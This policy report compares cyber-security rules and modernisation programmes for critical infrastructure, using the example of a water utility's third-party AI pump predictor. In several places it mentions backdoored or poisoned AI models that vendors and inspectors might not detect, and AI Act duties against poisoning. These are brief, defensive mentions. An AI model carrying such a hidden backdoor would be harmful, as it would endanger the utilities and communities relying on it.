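The EU's NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, makes a general security baseline compulsory. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to turn it into national law, but many missed the deadline. It covers 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health, drinking water and waste water. An organisation is normally in scope if it has at least 50 staff, or if its turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. Governments can add smaller organisations whose failure would be serious.

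Operators must manage the security of their supply chains, considering the weaknesses of each direct supplier and the quality of its development practices. They must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

The duty to assess suppliers covers AI vendors, although it does not mention AI. Its main limit is that it applies only to direct suppliers, so the utility has to consider its predictor's vendor but not the developer whose model the vendor downloaded. However, NIS2 allows EU authorities to assess the risks of a whole critical supply chain together, which could help them find a model or cloud provider that many operators share.

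NIS2 has no separate rule for old equipment. It requires security measures to be appropriate to the risk, taking account of cost and current technology. A utility could therefore argue that isolating an old controller is enough. Whether a regulator would agree depends on the country and the case.

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 is also binding. Operators of many critical assets must have a written programme for managing cyber, personnel, supply chain and physical risks. They must also follow a recognised cyber security framework, such as NIST's, or an equivalent. They have 12 hours to report an incident with a significant impact on the service, and 72 hours for less serious ones. The law covers water utilities with at least 100,000 water or sewerage connections, so many smaller utilities fall outside it. Operators have to manage AI vendors as a supply chain risk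 and legacy controllers as a cyber risk, but the law does not specify how.

### Britain's unfinished bill

Britain's current rules are the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018. They cover cloud providers above a certain size and essential services, including water companies that supply at least 200,000 people. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to managed service providers and data centres, and let regulators designate other suppliers as critical.

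The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the House of Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December. The trade association ADS explains in *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations* that the bill will take effect in phases once it passes, and that many measures will need further legislation.

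Regulated organisations would have to report serious incidents within 24 hours and give details within 72 hours, even if the service was still running. Cloud providers, managed service providers and data centres would then have to identify the customers likely to have suffered harm and tell them what had happened. This would help a utility whose vendor had lost its passwords, but not one whose vendor had released a worse model without announcing it.

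In August 2026 the UK government proposed new powers over suppliers it considers a threat to national security. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that a minister could order companies in sectors including energy, water, transport and health to stop buying from a particular vendor and to disable or remove equipment already installed. The powers are modelled on the law Britain used to restrict Huawei equipment in its 5G networks, but would have fewer safeguards. Ministers would not have to name the vendor in public or send it a copy of the order.

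The public notice would need to name only the company that received the order, so a neighbouring utility with the same predictor would not learn from it which product the government distrusted. Removing installed equipment would take longer than cancelling a subscription. A plant that can stop only once a year might need many months to replace its controllers safely.

Several other proposals concern AI directly. An amendment of 19 October would help the government find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details to follow in later legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) criticises what appears to be the same amendment, arguing that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in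 the world and test their products. Ministers were also considering whether to limit access to AI systems that could seriously endanger national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

Another of the August amendments summarised in MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to 'hostile states' face UK block* (2026) would require regulated AI services to prove that they cannot carry out or support attacks on critical infrastructure. A developer would struggle to prove this about a general-purpose model, because ordinary tests cannot rule out a backdoor.

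The bill's coverage of software makers was also disputed. In an amendment list in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, Lord Birt proposes including anyone who creates, distributes or supports software for others. This broad wording could cover the predictor's vendor and perhaps the repository from which the vendor downloaded the model.

### NIST's drafts on AI security

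NIST is working on three documents that could give US operators an AI security standard, but none is final. It renamed two of its projects after an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

The most advanced of the three applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is a voluntary list of security outcomes, such as having an up-to-date inventory of equipment, and a "profile" adapts it to a particular purpose. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, dates from December 2025. The project covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and the use of AI for defence. According to NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, the agency was still reviewing public comments in November 2026.

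The second project is more detailed. NIST maintains a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which federal agencies must use and operators may use. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

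The predictive AI overlay closely fits the pump predictor because it is for organisations that use or fine-tune a predictive model. The overlays will also protect AI components such as training data, weights and settings, which a general baseline can easily omit. So far, however, NIST (2026) has published only an annotated outline of this overlay, released in January. A concept paper from August 2025 covers the whole series. NIST has also suggested matching the catalogue to its existing guidance for AI developers, but only if resources allow.

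The third project is specifically about critical infrastructure. In a two-page *Concept Note* of 7 April 2026, Sheh and Stanley propose a profile that would help operators choose risk management practices and explain their needs to AI developers and suppliers. They name legacy systems, scattered sites and limited resources among the conditions the profile must suit. Their examples include monitoring systems that detect drift, where a plant has changed beyond the conditions in which engineers tested the model. The note describes plans and sets no requirements.

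NIST is also revising its general OT guide. It released a draft, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), on 21 September and accepted comments until 30 November. The draft expands the material on water systems, building automation and connections between industrial devices and the cloud, but NIST does not mention AI in its summary of the changes. The US Department of Energy published a voluntary cloud security profile for energy companies on 1 December, according to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026).

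### The UK code and the ETSI standard

Europe already has a finished, voluntary baseline for AI security. The British government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, used it as the basis for a technical specification that April and then for a full European Standard, EN 304 223, at the end of the year. The code's 13 principles run from the design of an AI system to the disposal of its data and models.

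The code divides responsibility between developers, who create or adapt a model, and "system operators", who deploy it. The pump predictor's vendor would be both, because it fine-tunes the model and runs the service. The water utility would be an end user, even though it operates the infrastructure.

Several provisions deal with weaknesses that the general baselines leave open:

- A developer that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured component should justify the choice and add protections.
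- Developers should publish fingerprints of model files so that others can check them.
- System operators should tell end users before they update a model.
- Developers should treat a major update as a new version, test its security again, and help customers to evaluate it, for example with early access.

The last two would help the utility whose uncommon pumps got worse predictions after an update. It could test the new version on its past failure records and ask to stay on the old version if the results were poor. However, the standard covers security and sets no minimum accuracy. It also has no provisions specific to connecting AI to old controllers, and vendors can ignore it unless a customer or regulator requires compliance.

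### The Cyber Resilience Act

Product rules make the seller responsible for security, which helps buyers too small to negotiate. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including PLCs and gateways. It came into force in December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products within 24 hours of learning about them. Their remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027.

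From that date, a manufacturer must not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must take care that third-party components do not weaken the product's security. It must draw up an SBOM but does not have to give it to customers. It must also provide free security updates for at least five years, or longer if the product's expected life is longer. The period can be shorter only if people are likely to use the product for less than five years. Where possible, the manufacturer must deliver these updates separately from changes to the product's functions. That could let a utility install an urgent fix without also accepting a new model.

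The act covers a vendor's cloud service if the vendor designed it and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The predictor's gateway would therefore probably bring the service under the act. If the utility instead uploaded its readings through an ordinary website, the act would probably not cover the service.

Most old equipment is exempt from the act's design and update rules. A product that reached the EU market before 11 December 2027 has to meet them only if someone substantially modifies it after that date, although the manufacturer must still report exploited flaws. A controller sold in November 2027 and used for 15 years could therefore run until 2042 without meeting the design and update rules. The act also exempts identical spare parts. These exemptions are sensible, since few manufacturers could redesign products from the 1990s, but they leave operators to protect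 most of the equipment now in use.

### When infrastructure AI counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use, whereas the British bill focuses on suppliers. The Act's high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

A safety component is one that performs a safety function or that endangers people or property if it fails. The act's introductory text gives water pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components used only for cyber security. The next table applies these tests to a water utility. A regulator or court might decide the less certain cases differently.

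| Use of AI | Is it likely to be high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Warning of dangerous water pressure | Yes |
| Ranking pumps for maintenance | Probably not, if other alarms and inspections protect the public |
| Starting pumps when electricity is cheap | Only if a failure could endanger people or property |
| Detecting intruders on the office network | No |

AI that controls the pumps directly is harder to classify as a safety component. The definition in the main text makes no exception for a model the plant cannot run without. A vendor would therefore be unwise to rely on the introductory text, which might seem to exclude such a model because it describes safety components as "not necessary in order for the system to function".

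Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, record events automatically and make human oversight possible. They must also protect the system against data poisoning and tampering with the model. Organisations that use a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. For critical infrastructure, providers generally assess their own compliance, without an outside body.

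These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments the EU adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. AI in certain products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. That later date will matter more to hospitals, because their ventilation and door locks are not on the list of high-risk infrastructure uses.

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. It is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant design change, so a vendor could update an exempt model many times before the question is settled. The act makes no special provision for AI connected to old controllers, but a provider's risk assessment would have to consider the conditions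 in which customers will use the system.

The act also requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. Developers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Makers of general-purpose models have had separate documentation duties since August 2025. A model trained only on machine readings would probably not be general-purpose, because it can do just one kind of task.

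### How the standards compare

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Legal force | Who it covers | Main point for third-party AI | Old equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA performance goals 2.0 | Voluntary | US operators | Contracts require vendors to report incidents and flaws | Compensating controls, and priority for replacing devices with weak passwords |
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it | Operators, integrators and product makers | Makers manage risks from outside components | Partial compliance with compensating measures |
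| NIS2 | Binding through national laws | Medium-sized and large EU operators, and many cloud providers | Operators assess direct suppliers | No specific rule; measures must fit the risk |
| Australia's 2018 act | Binding | Operators of designated critical assets | Operators manage supply chain risks | No specific rule |
| UK NIS Regulations | Binding | Larger operators and cloud providers | General duty to manage security risks | No specific rule |
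| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law | Would add managed service providers, data centres and critical suppliers | Some vendors would have to warn affected customers | Ministers could order the removal of installed equipment |
| NIST's AI profiles and overlays | Unfinished; voluntary for operators | AI developers and users | Would cover training data and weights | One concept note names legacy systems |
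| UK AI code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | AI developers and the organisations that deploy AI | Notice and fresh tests when models change | No specific provision |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties binding now, the rest from December 2027 | Makers of products sold in the EU | Vendors check outside components | Exempts most products sold before December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Apply from December 2027 | Providers and users of high-risk AI | Protection against poisoning and tampering | Exempts most earlier AI systems until their design changes |

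### Which rules reach the pump predictor?

Suppose a European water utility with 200 staff buys the predictor in 2028, when the postponed EU rules apply. The vendor has 30 staff and sells the gateway together with its cloud service. The vendor built its model from one that a research group had published for free.

The utility falls under NIS2, so it must assess the vendor's security and report serious incidents. A utility with only 40 staff and a small budget would normally be exempt, even if it used the same pumps and predictor.

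The vendor is probably too small to fall under NIS2, but the Cyber Resilience Act covers its gateway and the cloud service behind it. The AI Act's high-risk rules probably do not apply, because the predictor only helps plan maintenance. They could apply if the utility later asked for a version that monitors pressure and shuts down a pump before a pipe bursts.

No binding rule applies to the research group, because its model is free, is not general-purpose and was not published as part of a business. The vendor has to take care when it uses the model, but even a careful vendor can miss a backdoor. If the research group had been careless with its data, each vendor that used the model would have to discover the problem separately.

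In Britain, the current regulations would cover the utility if it supplied at least 200,000 people, but the vendor would probably be too small. The bill could cover the vendor if a regulator designated it a critical supplier, which seems unlikely for a product that only gives advice. In the United States, none of the standards in the table would bind the utility, the vendor or the research group.

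The predictor also depends on readings from the old controller, but the EU does not require the controller's manufacturer to repair a design from the 1990s. Under NIS2, the utility remains responsible for the risk, and its most realistic protection is a firewall or a separate sensor.

A bad model update is the most likely of these problems to occur without an attacker, and no binding rule clearly covers it. If an update made the predictions worse for this utility without causing an outage or involving a break-in, the vendor would have no vulnerability to report under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the utility would probably have no incident to report under NIS2. ETSI's standard does cover such updates, so the utility could write two of its provisions into the contract, requiring the vendor to give notice before each update and to provide the new version in time for the utility to test it on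 its own pump records.

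## What have modernisation programmes achieved?

A standard can require a water utility to protect or replace its old controllers, but somebody has to fund and do the work. Governments have tried four approaches: replacing old systems, ordering organisations to remove unsupported devices, giving weak operators free help, and coordinating the repair of software flaws across sectors. They have been replacing old systems the longest, often with poor results. The main US programmes for removal, free help and coordination date from 2026 and have published few results.

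### Replacing old government systems

US federal agencies normally receive funding one year at a time, but replacing a large computer system takes several years. Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017 to address this mismatch. An agency proposes a project, a board of officials decides whether to fund it, and the agency receives the money in instalments as it meets agreed milestones. The original rules gave the agency five years to repay the fund, ideally from the new system's savings.

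The fund started with $100 million, and Congress added $1 billion in 2021. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that agencies planned to save substantial sums but had saved very little. Savings are a poor measure of security, since a project can retire a dangerous system without saving any money, but they matter here because the fund relies on repayment. The fund's authority to make new awards expired in December 2025, before Congress had renewed it. The fund was also small for its task, since federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on IT, about 80 per cent of it on running and maintaining existing systems.

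In 2019 the GAO identified ten critical federal systems that most needed modernising. One of them helped operate dams and power plants, and included hardware its makers no longer supported. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of the ten. That July the GAO published a new list of 11 systems, seven of which had known security weaknesses.

The UK government has a register of legacy systems, which departments score by the likelihood of failure and the harm it would do. In 2021 the government set aside £2.6 billion over three years for cyber security and legacy IT. The National Audit Office found that in March 2024 departments still had no fully funded repair plan for 120 (53 per cent) of the 228 systems on the register. Ministers can at least use the register to see which systems need money first. The United States has no public equivalent for the controllers in its water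 and power plants.

### Forty years of air traffic control projects

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, has been replacing its main computers since the early 1980s.

| Project | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Automation System | $2.5 billion, finished by 1996 | The estimate reached $7.6 billion, and in 1994 the FAA cancelled or cut back most of the work |
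| En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM) | $2.1 billion, finished by the end of 2010 | About $2.5 billion, finished in March 2015 |
| NextGen, a wider programme that includes satellite navigation and digital messages | Finished by 2025 | More than $15 billion spent by the end of 2024, for about 16 per cent of the expected benefits |
| New system announced in 2025 | Finished by the end of 2028 | Congress provided a first $12.5 billion in July 2025 |

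In its first project, the FAA tried to replace hardware, software and controllers' workstations together. It had spent about $2.6 billion by the time it restructured the work, and about $1.5 billion of that was wasted. ERAM was narrower, replacing the computers that track high-altitude flights at 20 control centres, starting with Salt Lake City and Seattle. Tests at those two centres revealed serious software faults, and controllers went back to the old system while engineers fixed them. The project finished more than four years late and about a fifth over budget.

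In January 2023 the system that sends safety notices to pilots failed, and the FAA stopped departures across the country. The agency then assessed all 138 of its air traffic control systems. It rated 51 as unsustainable and 54 as potentially unsustainable, together 76 per cent of the total, for reasons such as a lack of spare parts, according to the GAO's 2024 review. The target of 2028 looks optimistic, because the FAA took about 12 years to replace one major system with ERAM at 20 sites. That rollout was slow but was completed, which also supports replacing a water utility's controllers one station at a time.

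### Ordering agencies to remove unsupported devices

Edge devices, such as firewalls, routers and the gateways staff use to log in from home, sit on the boundary of a network, where outsiders can reach them. According to CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet issued with the FBI and Britain's NCSC, a device becomes unsupported when its manufacturer stops monitoring it for defects and issuing fixes. State-backed attackers use unsupported devices to enter networks and then move on to newer, supported systems.

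CISA's directive BOD 26-02, from February 2026, orders federal civilian agencies to get rid of them. HSToday's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Strengthen Edge Device Security* explains that it covers both hardware and software. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* sets out most of the timetable, which begins with updating at once any device that agencies can patch without breaking an essential function. The later deadlines are:

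- May 2026: agencies list their devices that appear on CISA's register of unsupported products.
- February 2027: they remove and replace devices whose support had already ended.
- August 2027: they remove the other unsupported devices they have found.
- February 2028: they have a permanent process for finding devices that are about to lose support.

The timetable runs for 24 months, including the final step (GovCIO Media, *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*). The first removal deadline is still two months away, so the best guide to compliance is how agencies responded to earlier orders.

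The record is discouraging. A CISA directive of December 2024 gave agencies until June 2025 to adopt secure settings for their cloud services. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that an inspector general found 88 of 102 agencies had not adopted all the compulsory settings. In February 2026, 78 still had not. The inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives. An agency that missed a single setting counted as a failure, so the figures may leave out a lot of partial progress. Even so, most agencies fell short on a task that usually costs less than buying and installing new equipment.

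An emergency can speed up modernisation. In September 2025 attackers were exploiting two flaws in Cisco firewalls, and CISA's *ED 25-03* gave agencies days to find every affected device, check it for intruders and disconnect those that were no longer supported. Two months later, however, CISA found that some devices agencies had reported as patched were running software versions that were still vulnerable.

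BOD 26-02 does not bind water utilities, though CISA and its partners urge them to follow it. It is still relevant to operators of old equipment because the firewall that shields an unpatchable PLC is itself an edge device. If a firewall lasts the three to five years that NIST gives for IT, a controller that runs for 15 years will need three to five of them. A utility that does not replace its firewall will eventually have an unsupported firewall protecting an unsupported controller.

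Removal orders work best on fairly standard products like these, which staff can often replace in one night. An order to remove every unsupported PLC would be far harder to carry out, because each one runs a program written for its own plant.

### Free help for Texas water utilities

Many utilities know what is wrong with their systems but lack the money or staff to fix it. Project Watershed 250, which the White House launched in Texas on 31 August 2026, offers them free services for six months. *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) names 13 companies taking part, including Microsoft, Google, the industrial security company Dragos and the AI developer Reflection AI. The White House had been planning the pilot for months before the summer's attacks on water systems.

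Project Watershed 250's services range from security assessments to hands-on repairs, according to *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*, the launch announcement from Texas Cyber Command, the state agency that runs the project. *Project Watershed 250 Tests Texas Water Cyber Defenses* (Abdullahi, 2026) also lists AI tools and red teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Hands-on repair is probably the most valuable of these to a small utility, because an assessment that lists 40 problems helps little if the only technician is also responsible for the pumps.

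Texas Cyber Command counts more than 7,400 public water systems and 3,000 wastewater plants in the state, but its announcement does not give the number of participating utilities. At a hypothetical rate of 100 water systems every six months, the project would need 37 years to reach all 7,400. The pilot could still be worthwhile if the companies found a few common faults that other utilities could fix on their own, such as PLCs exposed to the internet. Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said at the launch event that lessons from Texas would guide any expansion to other states.

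### Project Lifeline 250

The second pilot, for rural hospitals in South Carolina, began on 26 October 2026 and also lasts six months. The federal health department and the National Cyber Director's office organised it jointly, according to *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals* (Geller, 2026). Health care organisations reported 804 large data breaches in 2025, affecting more than 140 million people, according to *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina* (Starks, 2026).

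Project Lifeline 250 goes further than the Texas pilot. Its companies are supposed to bring physical back-up devices to a hospital after an attack so that it can continue critical care, and to identify and replace high-risk and legacy devices. Replacement could make a lasting difference because the new devices stay after the free services end. Cairncross's statement at the launch did not say how many devices the project would replace.

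One known participant in the pilot is a hospital in Newberry, according to Greenville Business Magazine's *Newberry Hospital Chosen for Free Federal Cybersecurity Pilot Program* (2026). Muoio (2026), in *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program*, writes that the pilot will also evaluate which technologies are suitable for nationwide use. That gives the companies a commercial reason to take part, so the evaluation would be more convincing if someone other than the suppliers did it.

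The National Cyber Director's office has not said what happens when either pilot ends. A hospital that comes to rely on a free monitoring service may have to start paying for it or switch it off in April 2027. Starks notes that the office has so far worked, or publicly discussed working, only with Republican-led states.

Other federal help is shrinking. The day after the Texas launch, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA's regional staff would stop carrying out six kinds of free assessment because of their workload. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA is also conducting a year-long review of its services as it rebuilds after staffing cuts. Operators in Texas may therefore gain a free assessment while operators in states without a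 pilot lose one they could previously request.

### Gold Eagle

AI tools are finding flaws faster than people can check and repair them, as the Project Glasswing ledger showed. The US government launched Gold Eagle on 14 July to help organise the checking and repair (White House, 2026). It is a clearinghouse that receives reports of software flaws and directs them to whoever can act on them. The Treasury, the Department of War and CISA run the clearinghouse with software companies, open-source groups and infrastructure operators.

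Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, a law firm's summary, says the clearinghouse coordinates scanning so that organisations do not search the same program for the same flaws, finds flaws and checks that they are real, and helps to decide which repairs are most urgent and to distribute the patches. In August, CISA and the Treasury introduced a tool that spots duplicate reports and supports checking, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. This is a sensible place to start, since more than a fifth of the entries in Anthropic's ledger were duplicates.

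Gold Eagle has no new money or legal powers; the White House says it uses the government's existing authorities and resources. Companies' participation is voluntary, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), so Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but cannot order them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that at the launch the administration had not named the agency that would run it from day to day or explained how it would protect sensitive data. The lack of detail on data protection is serious because a database of unrepaired flaws in American infrastructure would be a valuable target for spies.

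Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. The White House reported in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws. It did not say how many had been repaired, which would be a much better measure of success than the number received.

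Suppose Gold Eagle reduced the average time between the discovery of a flaw and the release of a patch from 60 days to 10.

| Organisation | Total wait before | Total wait after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office that installs patches in three days | 63 days | 13 days | 79 per cent |
| Plant with one outage a year, which waits 182.5 days on average | 242.5 days | 192.5 days | 21 per cent |

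Both organisations save 50 days, but the plant remains exposed for more than six months. A warning about which flaws attackers are using would help the plant more than a faster patch, because staff could block the dangerous connection at the firewall until the patch is installed.

In late November the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated effort that includes modernising federal systems. Modernising these systems could strengthen the agencies that operators turn to for help, but it would not by itself replace a controller at a local water utility.

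### How do the four approaches compare?

The table shows published results up to early December 2026. It leaves out air traffic control, whose record is above.

| Approach | Money | Who it covers | Results so far | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement: US fund and critical systems | More than $1 billion for the fund | Federal agencies | Very small savings by 2023; three of ten critical systems modernised by 2025 | Projects outlast budgets |
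| Replacement: UK register | £2.6 billion over three years, shared with other cyber security work | Government departments | 108 of 228 systems had fully funded plans in 2024 | Too little money for known problems |
| Removal: BOD 26-02 | Agencies' own budgets | Federal civilian agencies | First removals due by February 2027 | CISA cannot enforce its orders |
| Direct help: Texas and South Carolina | Companies' free services | Water utilities and rural hospitals | Services on offer; no published count of weaknesses fixed | Six-month limit and small scale |
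| Coordination: Gold Eagle | Existing federal resources | Software makers and operators that volunteer | Reports received and ranked; no published count of repairs | Operators must install patches themselves |

The programmes with large budgets mostly serve governments' own systems, while those that reach water utilities and hospitals depend on volunteers. None of the programmes in the table offers a small utility multi-year funding to replace its controllers. Direct help comes closest to meeting such a utility's current needs, because staff can change a default password or take a PLC off the internet within a six-month pilot.

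### The economics of replacing a controller

Programmes often stall because waiting looks cheaper, even to a careful manager. Suppose a water utility has 32 pump stations with old controllers. Replacing them costs $60,000 per station, including design, programming and testing, or $1.92 million in all. A firewall for each old controller costs $8,000, or $256,000 in all, plus $1,000 a year for upkeep. The utility can spend $400,000 a year on equipment.

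The operator could protect every station with a firewall this year, or replace six controllers and leave 26 stations as they are. The firewalls would reduce more risk in the first year. But if the manager makes the same choice every year, the controllers will never be replaced.

Postponing a $60,000 purchase by five years saves about $13,000 in today's money if the utility pays 5 per cent interest. Buying and maintaining the firewall over those years costs about $12,300. On these figures, waiting saves only about $700 per station, and one emergency order for a scarce spare part could cancel that saving. But if the new controller would need the same firewall, waiting is still much cheaper on these figures. Better security alone will therefore often not justify early replacement. The case is stronger when a station needs a new pump or electrical panel anyway, because engineers can then combine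 the design work and shut the station down only once.

These sums also leave out the harm to the public if an attack succeeds. A utility that stops supplying water for two days loses some income, but its customers, local businesses and the nearest hospital suffer most of the harm. This is a good argument for public funding, since a utility on its own will tend to spend less on protection than the community would want.

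### Yearly budgets and double running

At six stations a year, the utility would finish in the sixth year. Its council approves spending one year at a time, and could divert the money in any year because of a drought, an election or a burst main.

Stopping early is especially wasteful because the utility has to run both systems until the last station changes over. Suppose the old controllers cost $100,000 a year in engineering software, spare parts and staff training, however many remain in use. After four years the utility has replaced 24 of its 32 controllers and spent three quarters of the budget, but it still pays $100,000 a year for the old system, plus the upkeep of the new one. If the council then cancels the project, the utility will have higher running costs than before.

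Double running can also create security problems. The two systems have to exchange readings, so engineers build temporary connections between them, and each connection gives attackers another way in. The utility can limit this risk by completing one district at a time and removing its links to the old system before starting the next.

### Regulated prices

A private water or electricity company usually cannot raise its prices whenever it buys equipment. In a common arrangement, a regulator lets the company recover the cost over the equipment's life and earn a return on the part it has not yet recovered. If the 32 controllers last 15 years and the permitted return is 6 per cent, customers pay $128,000 towards the cost and $115,200 towards the company's return in the first year, or about $12 each among 20,000 customers.

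For a utility with eight stations and 1,000 customers, the same calculation gives about $61 per customer. The controllers cost the same per station, but fewer customers share the cost. Small utilities may therefore put off replacement even when the owners and the regulator agree it is needed.

The water regulator in England and Wales also sets prices for five years at a time, so a company that discovers an urgent weakness in the second year may have to fix it from its existing budget. The regulator has good reasons to be strict, because customers cannot switch supplier and a company might describe any purchase as security. US federal energy regulators have tried to loosen a similar constraint on electricity companies. Since 2023, companies under their authority have been able to apply to spread the cost of some voluntary cyber security work over up to five years and earn a return on it. However,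 a company must first have the money and staff to plan the work, and the rule does not cover water.

### Scarce staff

More money does not always speed up modernisation. If an experienced engineer needs six weeks to replace a controller, replacing one at each of 32 stations takes 192 weeks, or four years for someone who works 48 weeks a year and has no other duties. The engineer best suited to the work is often the one who keeps the old controllers running. A contractor can write the new program, but someone who knows the plant has to explain, for example, why pump 3 must never start within ten minutes of pump 2.

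Governments face the same shortage. The National Audit Office found that one in three cyber security posts in the UK government was vacant or held by temporary staff in 2023–24. Free services ease the shortage only while they last, and the utility's own employees must take time to show visitors around the plant, supervise tests and approve every change.

### Do the programmes secure AI components?

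In their published aims, these programmes treat AI mainly as a tool for defenders. Texas utilities can get free AI tools, and Gold Eagle uses advanced models to find flaws. In 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund also paid for generative AI at the State Department. The stated tasks of the two pilots, the removal directive and the clearinghouse do not include checking the models that operators buy.

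The programmes would still give AI components some protection. If the water utility's pump predictor used a library with a known flaw, Gold Eagle could help the library's maintainers fix it. If a federal agency owned a similar gateway that was unsupported and reachable from the internet, the removal directive would apply. In Texas, a thorough assessment might reveal that the predictor's vendor can log in to the plant without a second proof of identity.

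All of these programmes would probably miss a poisoned model. It may have no faulty line of code for Gold Eagle to send to a maintainer, and a vendor can keep supporting a product that contains a hidden backdoor. An unannounced model update that makes predictions worse is even less like the problems these programmes are designed to find.

Modernisation can also add AI to a plant. A new controller may include a built-in model and need a connection to its maker, so a utility that replaces a 1990s PLC could gain password protection but come to depend on a supplier it knows little about. The pilots carry a similar risk because security tools often have wide access to a network. If hundreds of utilities accept the same free AI tool, they will all depend on one vendor's updates, as CrowdStrike's customers did when a faulty update crashed their computers in 2024.

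The organisers could reduce this risk with little extra work by asking each company to provide an AI bill of materials with its free tools, recording which utilities use the same tools, and giving every participant instructions for switching the tools off. Assessors who already visit pump stations could also ask which AI systems receive the station's data and whether any vendor can change those systems remotely. This would add a few minutes to each visit, and regulators could use the answers from Texas to make a first count of how many small water utilities depend on the same AI suppliers.

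## Should baseline standards be compulsory?

A Texas water utility can turn down free help from Project Watershed 250 and ignore CISA's performance goals without breaking any law. The vendor of its pump predictor can likewise ignore the ETSI standard on updates. People have argued for decades about whether governments should make baseline standards compulsory. AI adds to the argument because utilities now depend on suppliers whose products they have few ways to check.

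### The argument for compulsion

The argument has four premises:

1. An operator does not bear the full cost of its own failure, so it spends too little on preventing one.
2. Buyers cannot inspect a model well enough to tell a secure product from an insecure one.
3. Small buyers cannot bargain for better terms.
4. Operators share suppliers, so one weak supplier can harm many communities at once.

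The conclusion is that the market will supply too little security and that governments should set a legal minimum.

An operator can reject a worthwhile security measure when outsiders bear most of the cost of a failure. As a hypothetical example, suppose a two-day failure would cost a water utility $200,000 and cost households, businesses and a hospital another $2.8 million. A security measure priced at $10,000 a year would reduce the chance of that failure from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent. The utility would decline the measure because it would save only $2,000 a year on average. The average saving for the utility and everyone else affected would be $30,000 a year, three times the measure's price.

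This premise is weaker where a town owns its water utility, because the people who would suffer can vote for more spending. But voters know even less about the utility's controllers than its managers do. The premise also doesn't show that standards must be compulsory, because a subsidy of a little over $8,000 a year would persuade the same utility to buy the same measure.

A stronger reason for rules is that models are hard to inspect. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how good sellers can be driven out of a market when buyers cannot judge quality. If a careful vendor charges $40,000 for a predictor, a careless one charges $30,000, and the products look identical, most utilities will choose the cheaper one. A legal minimum would reduce the careless vendor's price advantage. However, a government inspector cannot see a backdoor in a model's weights either, so a workable rule would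 have to require evidence that can be checked, such as records of where training data came from, test results and notices of updates.

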